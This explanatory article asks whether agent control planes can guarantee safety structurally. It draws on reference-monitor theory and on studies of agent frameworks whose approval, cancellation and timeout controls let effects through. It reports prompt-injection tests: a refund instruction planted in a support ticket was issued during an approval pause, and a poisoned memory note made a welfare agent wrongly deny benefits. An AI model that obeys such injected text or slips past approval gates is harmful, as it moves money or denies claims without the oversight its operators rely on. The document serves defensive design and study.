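# Can the control plane of an AI agent guarantee safety by its structure?

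## What a control plane is, and when its safety counts as structural

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The software acts through tools, which are functions that look up a record, send an email, change a database or move money. A control plane is the software that decides whether, when and under whose authority those actions may take effect. A company that gives an agent access to customer accounts wants to know whether the control plane can rule out a particular bad outcome or only make it rarer. Computer security researchers studied a version of this question in the early 1970s, when the untrusted party was a person writing programs on a shared mainframe, and much of the vocabulary dates from then.

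### From a proposed call to a landed effect

A language model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a structured message with the tool's name and arguments, for instance `issue_refund(order=8841, amount=120)`. A framework, the library that runs the agent's loop, reads the message, finds the matching function and runs it. The function sends a request to an outside service, which moves the money. The framework then appends the service's reply to the model's input, and the model writes its next message, which may be another tool call or a final answer.

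The model can therefore act only through software that turns its output into tool calls. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, which explains the design of the cloud provider's gateway for agents, concludes that controls belong at this boundary. According to *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of approval and cancellation controls in agent frameworks, the software can discard a proposed action until the commit point. After that, the tool can no longer revoke the effect by itself. The commit point for an email is the handover for delivery, and for a payment it is the request that captures the money.

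For example, an online shop might have a support agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and email customers, with a rule that a human must approve every refund. A customer writes in about a broken kettle. The agent reads the order record and proposes a refund of $120, a supervisor approves it, the payment provider pays, and the agent emails a confirmation. The customer's message and the notes on the order are both part of the model's input, so either can carry a prompt injection, which is text in data that the model treats as an instruction.

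### One name for several products

The term "control plane" comes from networking. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) separates the control plane from the plane that forwards data. Agent vendors use the term for quite different things. In LangChain's documentation page *Control plane*, it means the part of a hosting product that creates, updates and deletes deployments. That part never connects directly to the plane where the agents run. Microsoft (2025) applied the term to Agent 365, a product for managing all of a company's agents, with a registry, access control, dashboards, links to office software and security tools. AWS uses it for the step at which an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, and treats the check on each tool call separately.

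The analyst firm Forrester has a definition closer to Microsoft's. Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* lists inventory, policy, monitoring, coordination and audit, and argues that oversight must sit outside the agent's execution loop so that it stays available when an agent misbehaves. That is a good argument for independence, but it doesn't settle whether the overseer can prevent anything. A component that only monitors detects a refund once the money has gone. To prevent the refund, a component must be in the path of the tool call, before the commit point. A product can have both kinds of component (Agent 365 also blocks suspect agents from company resources, according to Microsoft), so the label "control plane" doesn't show whether a product can prevent a given action. To find out, one has to follow a single tool call through the system.

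### The same rule in three places

Suppose the shop first puts its refund rule in the prompt: "Never issue a refund without a supervisor's approval." The model will usually comply. But the customer's message may claim that the supervisor has already approved, or the model may invent an approval after a long conversation. If the model acts on either, the refund goes out without any other part of the system failing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) classes such instructions as a best-effort heuristic with no formal guarantee of compliance.

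Next the shop's developer writes a callback, a function that the framework runs before `issue_refund` and that raises an error if it finds no approval on file. Persuading the model is no longer enough to get a refund, because the callback checks only the approval record. But the payment key still sits in the agent's process, and the callback covers only the calls that the framework sends through it. A payment can still go out without approval if a colleague adds a `goodwill_credit` tool and forgets to register the check, if a general-purpose tool for running code reads the key and contacts the payment provider directly, or if the callback crashes and the framework carries on. The framework may also pause one branch for approval while a parallel branch runs ahead, as Khan observed in all five tested frameworks that ship an approval gate before execution.

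In the last arrangement, the agent no longer holds the key. A separate service, the gate, holds the only key that the payment provider accepts. When the agent sends a request, the gate looks for an approval of that order and that amount, and it attaches the key and forwards the request only if it finds one. Commercial gateways can already supply keys. Netskope's *Governing Agentic AI at the Decision Point* describes AWS's gateway as supplying the outbound credentials. If the developer forgets the check on `goodwill_credit` in this arrangement, the new tool still cannot pay anyone because it has no key, so the mistake leads to a customer complaint instead of a financial loss.

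The gate can still fail. Someone may have left a second copy of the key in an old configuration file. The agent may have write access to the table of approvals, or control a browser in which a staff member is logged in to the payment provider's website. The gate's code may have a bug, and the supervisor may approve every request without reading it. Installing a gateway also does not by itself give the shop this arrangement. AWS limits its claim to tool traffic routed through the gateway, and an agent with its own key and its own network connection can send traffic elsewhere.

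### Anderson's three requirements

The gate is a modern case of an old design. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force asked to study how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not protect against a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run arbitrary programs. An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position as that user, since it has real access and is following a stranger's instructions.

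The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the check can switch it off.
- It must always run. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
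- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied them to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse, and several exercises had already broken into it. The refund callback has the same problem. The whole framework controls when the callback runs, so the whole framework becomes part of the security apparatus.

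Anderson was also sceptical of using attack exercises to establish security, because they can find flaws but can't show that none remain. By that reasoning, if a refund agent withstands a thousand injection attempts, its owner has useful evidence about those attempts but still doesn't know whether a different one would succeed.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limit for monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has access only to the past of the current run, not to its future or to what the program would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. First, the policy must judge each run on its own. Second, if a run is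 unacceptable after some finite number of steps, no continuation can make it acceptable, since the program might stop at that point. Third, every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after finitely many steps, or the monitor would never have grounds to halt it.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which forbid something from ever happening. A policy P is a safety property if every run σ that violates P has a finite beginning σ′ such that every run starting with σ′ also violates P. "No refund without approval" qualifies because an unapproved refund violates it as soon as it happens, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation.

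Schneider's device for enforcing such a property is a security automaton, a machine that changes state with each step of the program and halts the program when it has no permitted transition. For the shop, the state is a list of unspent approvals. Approving a $120 refund for order 8841 adds an entry, and issuing that refund removes it. An attempted refund with no matching entry halts the program. Cedar, the policy language of AWS's gateway, cannot keep such a list because it leaves out stateful operations to make policies easy to analyse. One of AWS's example policies permits refunds under $500, so it would allow ten refunds of $499 in a row unless another component kept a running total and supplied it with each request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) criticises existing policy engines in general for judging requests one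 at a time, when the harm may lie in a sequence of steps that each pass.

Liveness properties require that something eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. One example is "Every approved refund eventually reaches the customer." However long the customer has waited, the refund could still arrive, so a monitor can never declare the rule broken. Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce. After a customer pays, a monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but if the seller stops acting, the monitor can't get the service provided by halting the seller.

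Adding a deadline such as "within 48 hours" turns the rule into a safety property, since the violation now has a definite moment. A monitor still can't enforce it, because halting the program doesn't stop the deadline from passing. So being a safety property is necessary for this kind of enforcement but not sufficient. A monitor also can't enforce rules about information flow exactly, because whether an email gives away a secret depends partly on what the email would have contained had the secret been different, and one run doesn't show that. The monitor has to enforce a stricter rule instead, such as forbidding all email after the agent has read a confidential file.

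A strict control plane can satisfy a safety property while preventing the agent from doing useful work. For example, a gate that refuses every refund satisfies "no refund without approval". Schneider gives the extreme case of a policy that permits no runs at all and therefore implies every safety property. Khan likewise defines the duties of a stop control only as safety clauses, and deliberately leaves out whether a held action ever receives a decision.

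### Monitors that hold and release

Real gates can do more than halt a program. *Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) models monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert their own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the analysis to programs that may run forever, and proves that these monitors enforce strictly more than safety properties. In that paper, a monitor enforces a policy only if its visible output always obeys the policy and it leaves the meaning of already acceptable runs unchanged.

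A monitor that can edit a program's actions can withhold them while reporting success to the program, then release the whole batch once it is acceptable. Suppose the shop requires a refund and its confirmation email to go out together or not at all. A refund alone breaks this rule, but sending the email afterwards would repair the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the agent therefore cannot enforce the rule without also blocking acceptable runs. A monitor that edits can hold the refund until the agent proposes the email, then send both.

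The method works for what the paper calls infinite renewal properties, where an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. These include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit". Enforcing that property doesn't guarantee that an audit happens. The monitor in the proof withholds everything until the audit appears, so if the audit never comes, nothing becomes visible and the empty run counts as compliant.

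Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a real monitor can't do everything their model allows. It can't simulate sending an email, wait for a real reply, and then cancel the email as if it had never been sent. It also can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. Both limits apply to the refund. A gate can't hold back both the refund and its confirmation if the confirmation must quote the payment provider's reference number, because no gate can produce that number before the money moves. The gate also needs the payment key to release the refund.

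### A guarantee with conditions attached

Let A be a list of assumptions about the system around the model. The control plane guarantees a property P structurally if, whenever A holds, every run the system can produce satisfies P, whatever the model outputs. This includes outputs from a model that is mistaken, hijacked or deliberately trying to get round the rule. A measured success rate against attacks, however high, is not a structural guarantee, because it covers only the outputs that were tried.

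A may not include any assumption about what the model will write, or the definition would be empty. Even the prompt would meet it, because "if the model obeys the prompt, it issues no unapproved refund" is true, although it gives no assurance that the model will obey.

The assumptions behind structural safety are also conventions, since somebody has to keep the payment key out of the agent's reach and could make a mistake. No arrangement of software removes this risk entirely, but an operator can find out which machines hold a key and revoke the extra copies, while nobody can inspect everything a model might write. The callback falls in between, because someone has to check its assumption again each time a developer adds a tool.

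Palumbo and colleagues show what it looks like to write the assumptions down. Their monitor, FORGE, treats the model as a black box that may attempt anything. Its trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, consists of the code that intercepts actions, the code that tracks which events influenced which, and the monitor itself. They also assume that the policy expresses what the user wanted. One of their example rules is nearly the shop's:

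`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`

This rule blocks action *a* if *a* is a protected call and has no approval. FORGE treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so a lost approval record leads to a refusal, which is the failure the shop would prefer. But if nobody has labelled the new `goodwill_credit` tool as a protected call, FORGE treats it as unprotected. This rule then never applies, and the outcome depends on the remaining rules and the operator's chosen default.

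Whether anyone has proved a guarantee is a further matter. Tallam describes the invariants of the five-plane architecture as "argued structurally, not formally proved", and an informal argument of that kind may be right or may have a hole in it. Either way, the argument has to answer the same questions about a system. For the shop's refund they are these:

- Order: does the check finish before the commit point, including when branches run in parallel or the agent restarts halfway?
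- Authority: who approved, for which order and amount, and does the approval still hold when the money moves?
- Reversal: if a later step fails, what can the shop take back? It may be able to recover a refund with a new charge, which is compensation and not erasure, but it cannot unsend the email.
- Reach: does the agent have any other route to the payment provider?
- Trust: which code, keys and people have to behave correctly for the other answers to be true?

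## Six agent frameworks whose stop controls do not stop

Agent frameworks already let developers stop an agent by making a run wait for human approval, cancelling it or giving it a deadline. In *Stop Means Stop*, published in July 2026, Khan tested whether these controls in six open-source frameworks stop a run before the commit point. In each framework, at least one control let an effect through after an operator would have thought the agent had stopped.

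The frameworks differ in how they run several steps at once. LangGraph (version 1.2.7 in the tests with live models) runs a graph of steps in rounds, and LangGraph.js 1.4.7 ports that design to JavaScript. LlamaIndex Workflows passes events between steps, and Microsoft Agent Framework passes messages. The OpenAI Agents SDK runs the tool calls from a single model turn in parallel. CrewAI 1.15.1 coordinates a "crew" of agents.

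### What an operator expects from a stop

Khan sets out the operator's expectations as four clauses:

- B1, approval: while a run waits for a human decision, no effect that needs the decision happens.
- B2, rejection: an effect that the human rejects never happens.
- B3, resume: when the run continues after a pause, an effect that has already happened does not happen again.
- B4, cancellation and timeout: once the framework has reported that a run is cancelled or out of time, no further effect of that run happens.

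Khan derives these clauses from what the controls' names and documentation imply. The maintainers don't always promise everything the clauses require, so Khan calls the results contract mismatches and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

The basic tests use no language model. Each test runs a fixed plan through an unmodified framework, using a tool that logs when its effect happens, and compares the log with the clause. If an effect appears where the clause forbids it, the framework's scheduling is the cause, because no model is involved.

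### A refund that leaves during the approval pause

Suppose the online shop's developer builds the refund process as a LangGraph graph that splits into two branches. One branch sends the case to a supervisor and pauses for an answer. The other issues the refund. The developer assumes that pausing one branch stops the whole run, including the refund.

The refund doesn't wait for the supervisor's approval. LangGraph starts every step that is ready in the same round, called a superstep. The approval step pauses only its own branch, so the refund step runs to completion before LangGraph returns control to the program that would show the supervisor the question. By the time the supervisor can click "reject", the customer has already received the refund. This breaks both B1 and B2, and a faster supervisor wouldn't help. In one demonstration, a tool sent a real web request to a local server, and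 the request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

The same thing can happen when the approval is attached to the refund itself. If the confirmation email is sent from a parallel branch, the refund waits for approval, but the customer still receives an email promising $120 that the supervisor then refuses to pay.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows of three to eight steps, each with one approval step and one to three effects, and ran them through LangGraph to find out which effects happen during the approval pause. All 577 effects that were due in the same round as the approval step happened during the pause. None of the 363 effects downstream of the approval step did. The 331 effects on parallel branches that were due in a later round also did not happen during the pause, because it keeps LangGraph from starting another round.

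The 0 of 363 result is good news for developers. LangGraph's approval step holds back whatever comes after it, at least in the tree-shaped workflows that Khan generated, so developers can satisfy B1 by putting every effect behind the approval. But this is only a convention, which they must remember to follow each time they add a branch.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can catch some missing approval steps before deployment. It extracts the workflow graph from LangGraph and three other frameworks. One optional check removes all the human-approval steps from the graph and searches for a remaining path from the start to a sensitive tool. If it finds one, the agent can reach that tool without human approval. This check would flag the refund on the parallel branch, but it would miss the premature email unless someone had listed the email tool as sensitive.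 Xavier and colleagues assume that the framework executes the graph correctly, so the check doesn't cover what happens when a run resumes or an operator cancels it. With the OpenAI Agents SDK, the model chooses which calls to make in parallel each turn, so there may be no fixed graph to search.

A framework that froze every parallel branch at each approval would arguably be slow and annoying, and Khan agrees that unrelated branches should carry on. The expectation in B1 is only that an operator who requires approval before a refund means that the refund shouldn't happen yet, and isn't thinking about schedulers. That is a fair account of what operators want. It is less clear that the framework is at fault for the email on the parallel branch, because nobody had specified that the email depended on the supervisor's answer.

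### Resuming, cancelling and running out of time

B3 fails in LangGraph for a different reason. When a human answers, LangGraph runs the paused step again from its first line. Suppose one step books a courier to collect the broken kettle and then asks the supervisor about the refund. After the supervisor approves, the step starts over and books a second courier. When it reaches the approval request again, the request returns the supervisor's answer and the step continues. In Khan's random workflows, effects in other steps that had already completed did not repeat.

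Experienced LangGraph users know about this. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, one respondent tells developers to expect code before `interrupt()` to run again on every resume and calls this "the contract". The respondent recommends moving the work into an earlier step or recording that it has already happened, but developers have to know about the problem to do either.

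Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoid the double booking by storing completed work with the saved run. LlamaIndex Workflows also passed Khan's test, but it can still repeat some work. According to *durable workflows*, a page of the project's documentation, resuming a run skips completed steps but restarts any step that was in progress when the application saved its state, so developers should make side effects safe to repeat.

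Whether cancellation stops a tool depends on how the tool is written, which an operator can't see. If it is an asynchronous Python function, one that regularly yields control while it waits, Python can stop it at the next such point. If it is an ordinary blocking function, the framework runs it on a separate thread. Cancelling the run then stops the framework from waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running, so a refund can go out just after the operator sees "cancelled". Khan found effects like this after cancellation in all five Python frameworks. JavaScript is worse because it can't interrupt asynchronous work that has started. LangGraph.js acknowledged the abort signal, but the effect still happened.

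Timeouts have the same weakness, because a timeout is a cancellation triggered by a clock. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run in the tested releases, so Khan imposed a deadline from the surrounding program. In both cases, the effect still occurred after the deadline. LlamaIndex Workflows passed. The OpenAI Agents SDK stops asynchronous tools in time and does not allow timeouts on blocking tools, where it could not enforce them. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the effect still occurred.

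The tested version of CrewAI had no approval step before execution, and its human-input feature collects feedback only after a tool has run. Khan therefore leaves it out of the count for B1 and B2, which covers five frameworks and four distinct designs.

| Framework | Parallel effect during approval pause | Effect repeats on resume | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
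| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Blocking tools only | Yes, with an external deadline |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No, for completed steps | Yes, with blocking tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Blocking tools only | Yes, with an external deadline |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Blocking tools only | No; refuses timeouts on blocking tools |
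| CrewAI | Not comparable | Not tested | Yes | Effect lands before a late timeout error |

The "no" entries show that a framework can handle resumption and timeouts correctly, but none of the five frameworks with an approval step held back the parallel effect.

### How often models trigger the leak

A scripted plan can always trigger the leak. How often real models do so depends on how often they request several tool calls at once. Khan gave models from five families ten invented tasks, each with one consequential tool and two read-only tools, and ran each task 100 times. Among the runs that used the consequential tool, GPT-4o requested it together with a read-only call 14% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 2%. DeepSeek V4 Flash never did so in 975 runs. The rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs of a cleanup task,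 and Claude did so in 34 of 100 runs of a transfer task.

Khan first reached all the models through one shared service, where Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never combined calls. To test whether they were being cautious, Khan removed the dangerous tool and left only the harmless ones. GPT-4o still combined calls in 12 of 15 trials, while the other three did so in none of 90, so caution could not explain their low rates. When Khan reached the three families by other routes, Gemini and Llama did combine calls. The figures above for all three come from this second attempt.

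Next, Khan connected live models to a real LangGraph graph, using the three tasks most likely to cause the leak. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the consequential effect happened during the approval pause. Out of 300 runs per model, it happened in 133 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama, 26 for Claude and 0 for DeepSeek. GPT-4o produced similar counts with LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300). Every time a model asked for the calls together, the effect leaked. When Khan sent the effects through SoundGate, an external gate built for the study, none leaked.

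The 215 comes from a test graph that puts the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other, like the badly wired refund above. As Khan notes, LangGraph is bound to leak with this wiring whenever the two branches start together, and the uncertainty is how often the model produces a parallel plan. If the shop attached the approval to the refund tool itself, the calls running beside a paused refund would be harmless lookups. The dangerous case would then be a model that requests two consequential actions in one turn.

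Khan's evidence on that case too is mixed. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls, including 71 batches with a consequential call, none of which also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two or more writes together in 9 of its 52 batches. Claude never did, but it had only 19 batches.

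Khan also gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two separate effects, such as deploying a release and notifying the team, and ran each job 100 times. GPT-4o requested both effects in the same turn in all 500 runs. Khan chose the jobs because they needed two effects, so the result doesn't estimate how often agents request two effects in one turn in practice. But jobs with several writes are not rare. The reference solutions of τ-bench require at least two writes in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

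Khan concludes that the gap is latent in ordinary use and expects it to widen as parallel tool calls spread. The evidence that it will widen is weak. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, account for 189 of the 215 leaks. The newer Claude and Gemini models in the study combined calls less often, which doesn't suggest a trend towards more parallel writes, though five families are too few to establish the opposite trend. Anyone deploying a current model would have to repeat the measurement. The frameworks' own behaviour doesn't depend on the model's age, since the basic tests used no model.

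An attacker can also ask for the dangerous plan directly. Khan put an instruction to issue a refund into a support ticket and had four models each process the ticket 100 times. GPT-4o produced the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. All 121 refunds went out during the approval pause. The test used the same kind of graph, so the earlier caution about wiring applies. But the shop can't rely on the model usually doing one thing at a time, because a prompt injection can change that.

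### Thirteen reports from users

Khan also searched the public issue trackers for reports of these failures and found 13 direct incidents, all from LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six involved repeated execution on resume, five involved parallel approvals, and two involved work continuing after cancellation. One report describes a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after its run was cancelled or had timed out, so even the clean timeout result in the table may not hold for every program.

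The five parallel cases are weaker evidence than the others. They describe LangGraph mixing up several pending approvals, which points to the same missing barrier, but none reports that an action went ahead while a human was still deciding. This may rarely happen, or operators might not notice it or might blame the tool. The incidents confirm that users encounter the resume and cancellation faults outside a laboratory, but they don't show how often, because nobody knows how many runs had no trouble.

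### What Temporal fixes

A natural response is to replace the framework's machinery with a durable-execution engine, software that lets long-running programs continue after a crash. Temporal, the engine people most often suggest, records the result of each completed activity (a function that interacts with the outside world). After a restart, it reruns the program from the beginning but uses the recorded results instead of repeating the completed activities.

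Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, which passed the resume test. An effect that happened before the approval pause did not happen again, even when Khan forced the engine to replay the entire history. Khan had switched off automatic retries to keep them from affecting the results, so the test doesn't cover an activity that performs its effect, crashes before reporting success and then runs again as a retry.

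Temporal did not hold back parallel effects. When one branch was waiting for approval and another ran an activity, the activity took effect during the wait, and the later rejection did not undo it. Temporal's documentation never suggests that waiting on one branch pauses the others, so this behavior does not contradict it, but a shop that moved to Temporal to enforce its refund rule would still have the problem.

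Temporal relies on heartbeats for cancellation, signals that an activity sends while it works. An activity that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and stopped in time. A blocking activity without them completed its effect after the caller had received the cancellation. Activities that ran past their deadline also took effect after the timeout. Temporal documents both behaviours. Of the four clauses, Temporal ensures B3 by design, helps with B4 if the developer adds heartbeats, and leaves B1 and B2 to whoever arranges the branches.

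### What maintainers have fixed since

The LangGraph maintainers have repaired parts of the approval system. They merged a fix for single pending approvals and closed three bugs in the routing of parallel approvals in January 2026. The more general request, for a proper barrier when one step has several pending approvals, was still open as an enhancement in July.

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, August 2026) tested how newer releases, including LangGraph 1.2.9, CrewAI 1.15.2 and LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, save and resume runs. It doesn't show whether LangGraph 1.2.9 still lets a parallel refund through during a pause. Two faults that users had reported in LangGraph's 1.1 series are gone. Another was present in all five LangGraph releases Khan tried, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. If someone returns to a saved approval pause and gives a different answer, LangGraph stores the new answer but acts on the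 old one. After a process was killed, LangGraph also repeated work it had already recorded as complete.

The August study also provides the missing CrewAI result on resuming runs. CrewAI's documentation promises that restoring a run will not repeat completed work. Khan found that restoring a run did repeat completed methods, including ones with external effects, in every release that offered the feature.

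One crash fault remains unfixed. LangChain documents "sync" as the most durable of three LangGraph settings, which makes the framework write every checkpoint before the run continues. Khan reported that LangGraph saves a finished task's results and the checkpoint that replaces them in no fixed order. If the process crashes between the two writes, one computer may repeat the task's effect while another that crashes at the same point does not. Testing only on the second computer would not reveal the fault. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate, and three proposed code changes would enforce the order of the writes.

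Two servers can also cause a double refund by resuming the same approval at once, for instance when a supervisor's click arrives twice. Khan let several processes compete to resume one saved approval. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process triggered the effect, and in the other four, at least 93% did. Two competing machines duplicated the effect in all ten attempts. When the resumes arrived one after another, the effect happened once, so a test that clicks the button twice with a pause would miss the problem. Duplication is possible for about as long as the approved step takes to run. Khan has built an optional fix that claims the approval in the shared database before the step runs, so that one process proceeds and the others are refused. The fix's source code was still private when the study appeared.

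LangGraph's conformance suite would not catch a storage component that lets any number of workers write to the same run, because all 89 of its clauses use a single writer. In *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, a LangChain forum user reports deliberately building such a component and receiving the suite's top grade.

### Boundaries that developers must switch on

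Khan tested controls that a developer had turned on. In *The Containment Gap*, Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026) examined what frameworks enforce by default. They divide an agent into perception, reasoning, execution and memory, and argue that the whole can be unsafe even when each part is sound. In their account, a false statement that enters through perception can pass unchecked into an action or into memory, and from memory into every later decision.

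An audit of LangChain's agents, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK covered six protections: a policy check between reasoning and execution, limits on the tools available in each session, validation of what enters memory, checks at all remaining boundaries, authenticated messages between agents, and monitoring that intervenes when something looks wrong. Across the 18 combinations of framework and protection, none was on by default, ten needed configuration and eight were absent. AutoGPT, described in the audit as the most autonomous of the three, lacked five of the six protections.

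Under the audit's strict scoring, the OpenAI Agents SDK gets an "absent" for memory validation because it has no built-in memory, which is hardly the same failing as storing false statements unchecked. The audit also records only whether a mechanism exists, not whether it works, so Khan's study is a useful companion. The audit credits the SDK for tool guardrails that a developer can configure, while Khan found that the SDK's configured approval step still lets parallel calls run.

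Hossain and colleagues built a simulated welfare agent on LangChain to see what harm the missing memory check could allow. The agent approved claims from households of more than two people with an income below $40,000. After ten claims, the attacker wrote one false policy note into the agent's memory, saying to deny applicants from "Region B" with incomes under $30,000. From then on, the agent wrongly denied every eligible applicant the note targeted. This happened in all three repetitions with a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B, and it also happened with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5.

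A more complicated eligibility rule made the damage harder to spot. With GPT-4o-mini, wrongful denials in Region B rose from 25% to 87.5%, but overall accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90%, so an agency that monitored only overall accuracy would probably not have noticed.

Hossain and colleagues then added two checks. A memory validator searched each new entry for suspicious patterns, such as attempts to override policy or deny benefits to a particular group. It eliminated the corruption in every setting except the complicated rule with GPT-4o-mini, where a sixth of the targeted decisions were still wrong. A gate in front of the tools allowed only listed tools and permitted folders. It blocked all 100 attempts to misuse a tool, every one of which had succeeded without it.

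The paper treats these as two instances of the same remedy and offers a theorem that if a system has a policy gate and validates its memory writes, no single poisoned write can cause a lasting policy violation. But the proof assumes that the validator rejects every adversarial write. A validator that looks for patterns can't do this because an attacker can reword the note, a weakness Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. Persuasive wording doesn't affect the tool gate, which compares a tool's name with a list and works out which file a path really points to.

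The tool gate would not have helped the applicants in Region B, though, because a welfare agent is allowed to deny claims, and a poisoned denial is the same action as a correct one. To catch it, a gate would have to recompute the applicant's eligibility from trusted records. The rule in the experiment is simple enough that this takes two comparisons, so the agency would hardly need a language model to make the decision.

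## An external gate that every effect must pass

The tool gate that Hossain and colleagues built compares each call with a fixed list, so it treats a refund the same way whether a supervisor has approved or rejected it. SoundGate, Khan's repair for the leaks in the six frameworks, tracks those decisions. It is a small Rust program that runs as a separate process outside the framework. A wrapper around each tool sends SoundGate a request and runs the tool only if the reply is "release". The framework may still start a refund too early or lose track of a thread after a cancellation, but neither mistake moves money unless SoundGate has released the refund.

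### Wait, leak or ask permission

Khan argues that a framework with parallel steps has only three options, given two assumptions:

- A1: several branches of one step can run at the same time, and each branch's effects happen independently of the others.
- A2: an approval pauses only its own branch, and nobody can answer it until the framework hands control back to a program that can deliver the answer.

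Suppose an approval and a refund sit on separate branches of the same step. The system has three options. It can make every branch with an effect wait until all the approvals in the step have been answered, but then those branches no longer run in parallel. It can let some effects happen while an approval is pending. Or it can use an admission point, a component outside the step's own schedule that releases an effect only after a decision.

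In the proof, A1 means the refund can reach its commit point without waiting for the other branch. By A2, the supervisor's answer can't arrive until control has left the step, so the refund can reach that point before the supervisor answers. If nothing delays the refund until after the answer, it leaks. If the step's own scheduler delays it, Khan reasons, the scheduler delays every branch that has an effect. Anything else that delays it is an admission point.

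The weakest step is the claim that a scheduler that delays one effect must delay them all. A scheduler could hold only the effects that need approval and let the rest run, though it would then be acting as an admission point inside the framework. Khan allows for this and presents the argument as a description of the design options, not an impossibility theorem. A framework's maintainers could build the admission point into their own tool-calling code or accept the delays.

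The reasons for running the gate as a separate process are therefore practical. A fix inside a framework must be added to and preserved in every framework and version an organization uses, whereas the organization can install an external gate on its own. A fix inside a framework may also inherit the scheduling faults it was meant to correct.

### Five checks in a fixed order

Each request to SoundGate names a run and a key, and carries a flag for whether the effect needs approval. The key identifies the effect within the run, for example `refund:8841`. The gate then makes these checks:

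1. If an operator has cancelled the run, the gate refuses.
2. If the gate has already released this run and key, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
3. If a human has rejected this run and key, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the effect.
5. Otherwise, it records the effect as released and replies "release".

When a supervisor approves a held effect, the gate releases it unless someone has cancelled the run. Cancelling a run also drops everything the gate was holding for it.

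These rules give four properties, one for each failure that Khan measured. An effect that needs approval stays held until someone decides. A rejected effect stays rejected, even if the agent submits it again. The gate never releases more than one effect with the same run and key. After a run is cancelled, the gate releases nothing more from it.

The duplicate check has to come before the approval check. Otherwise, a restarted step could send an already paid refund to the supervisor again, and a second approval would pay the customer twice.

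SoundGate does not check whether the approval flag is right. If a wrapper submits a refund with the flag switched off, SoundGate releases the refund, and Khan leaves dishonest callers out of scope. The supervisor's decisions are better protected because each one must carry a code computed from a secret key, so an agent without that key can't forge an approval.

### The refund and the email at the gate

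In the badly wired LangGraph graph, the refund ran on one branch while the request for the supervisor's approval waited on another. With the wrapper in place, LangGraph still starts both branches in the same round, but the refund tool submits the refund under the key `refund:8841` and the gate holds it. If the supervisor approves, the gate releases the refund and the tool pays it. If the supervisor rejects it, no money moves, and the gate blocks any later attempt under that key in the same run.

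The email needs a separate request and a separate decision. If the developer has marked it as needing approval, the gate holds it too, and the supervisor has to reject both effects to stop them. If the developer has marked it as harmless, the gate still releases the premature email at once. SoundGate enforces the link between the email and the approval only if someone has declared it.

Replay is simpler. When LangGraph restarts the step that booked a courier, the step submits the booking again under the same key. The gate refuses the duplicate, the wrapper reports that the tool did nothing, and the step continues to the supervisor's answer. In Khan's test, the effect happened exactly once. But a step that needs the tracking number from the original booking would have to get it elsewhere, because the gate returns a refusal instead of the earlier result.

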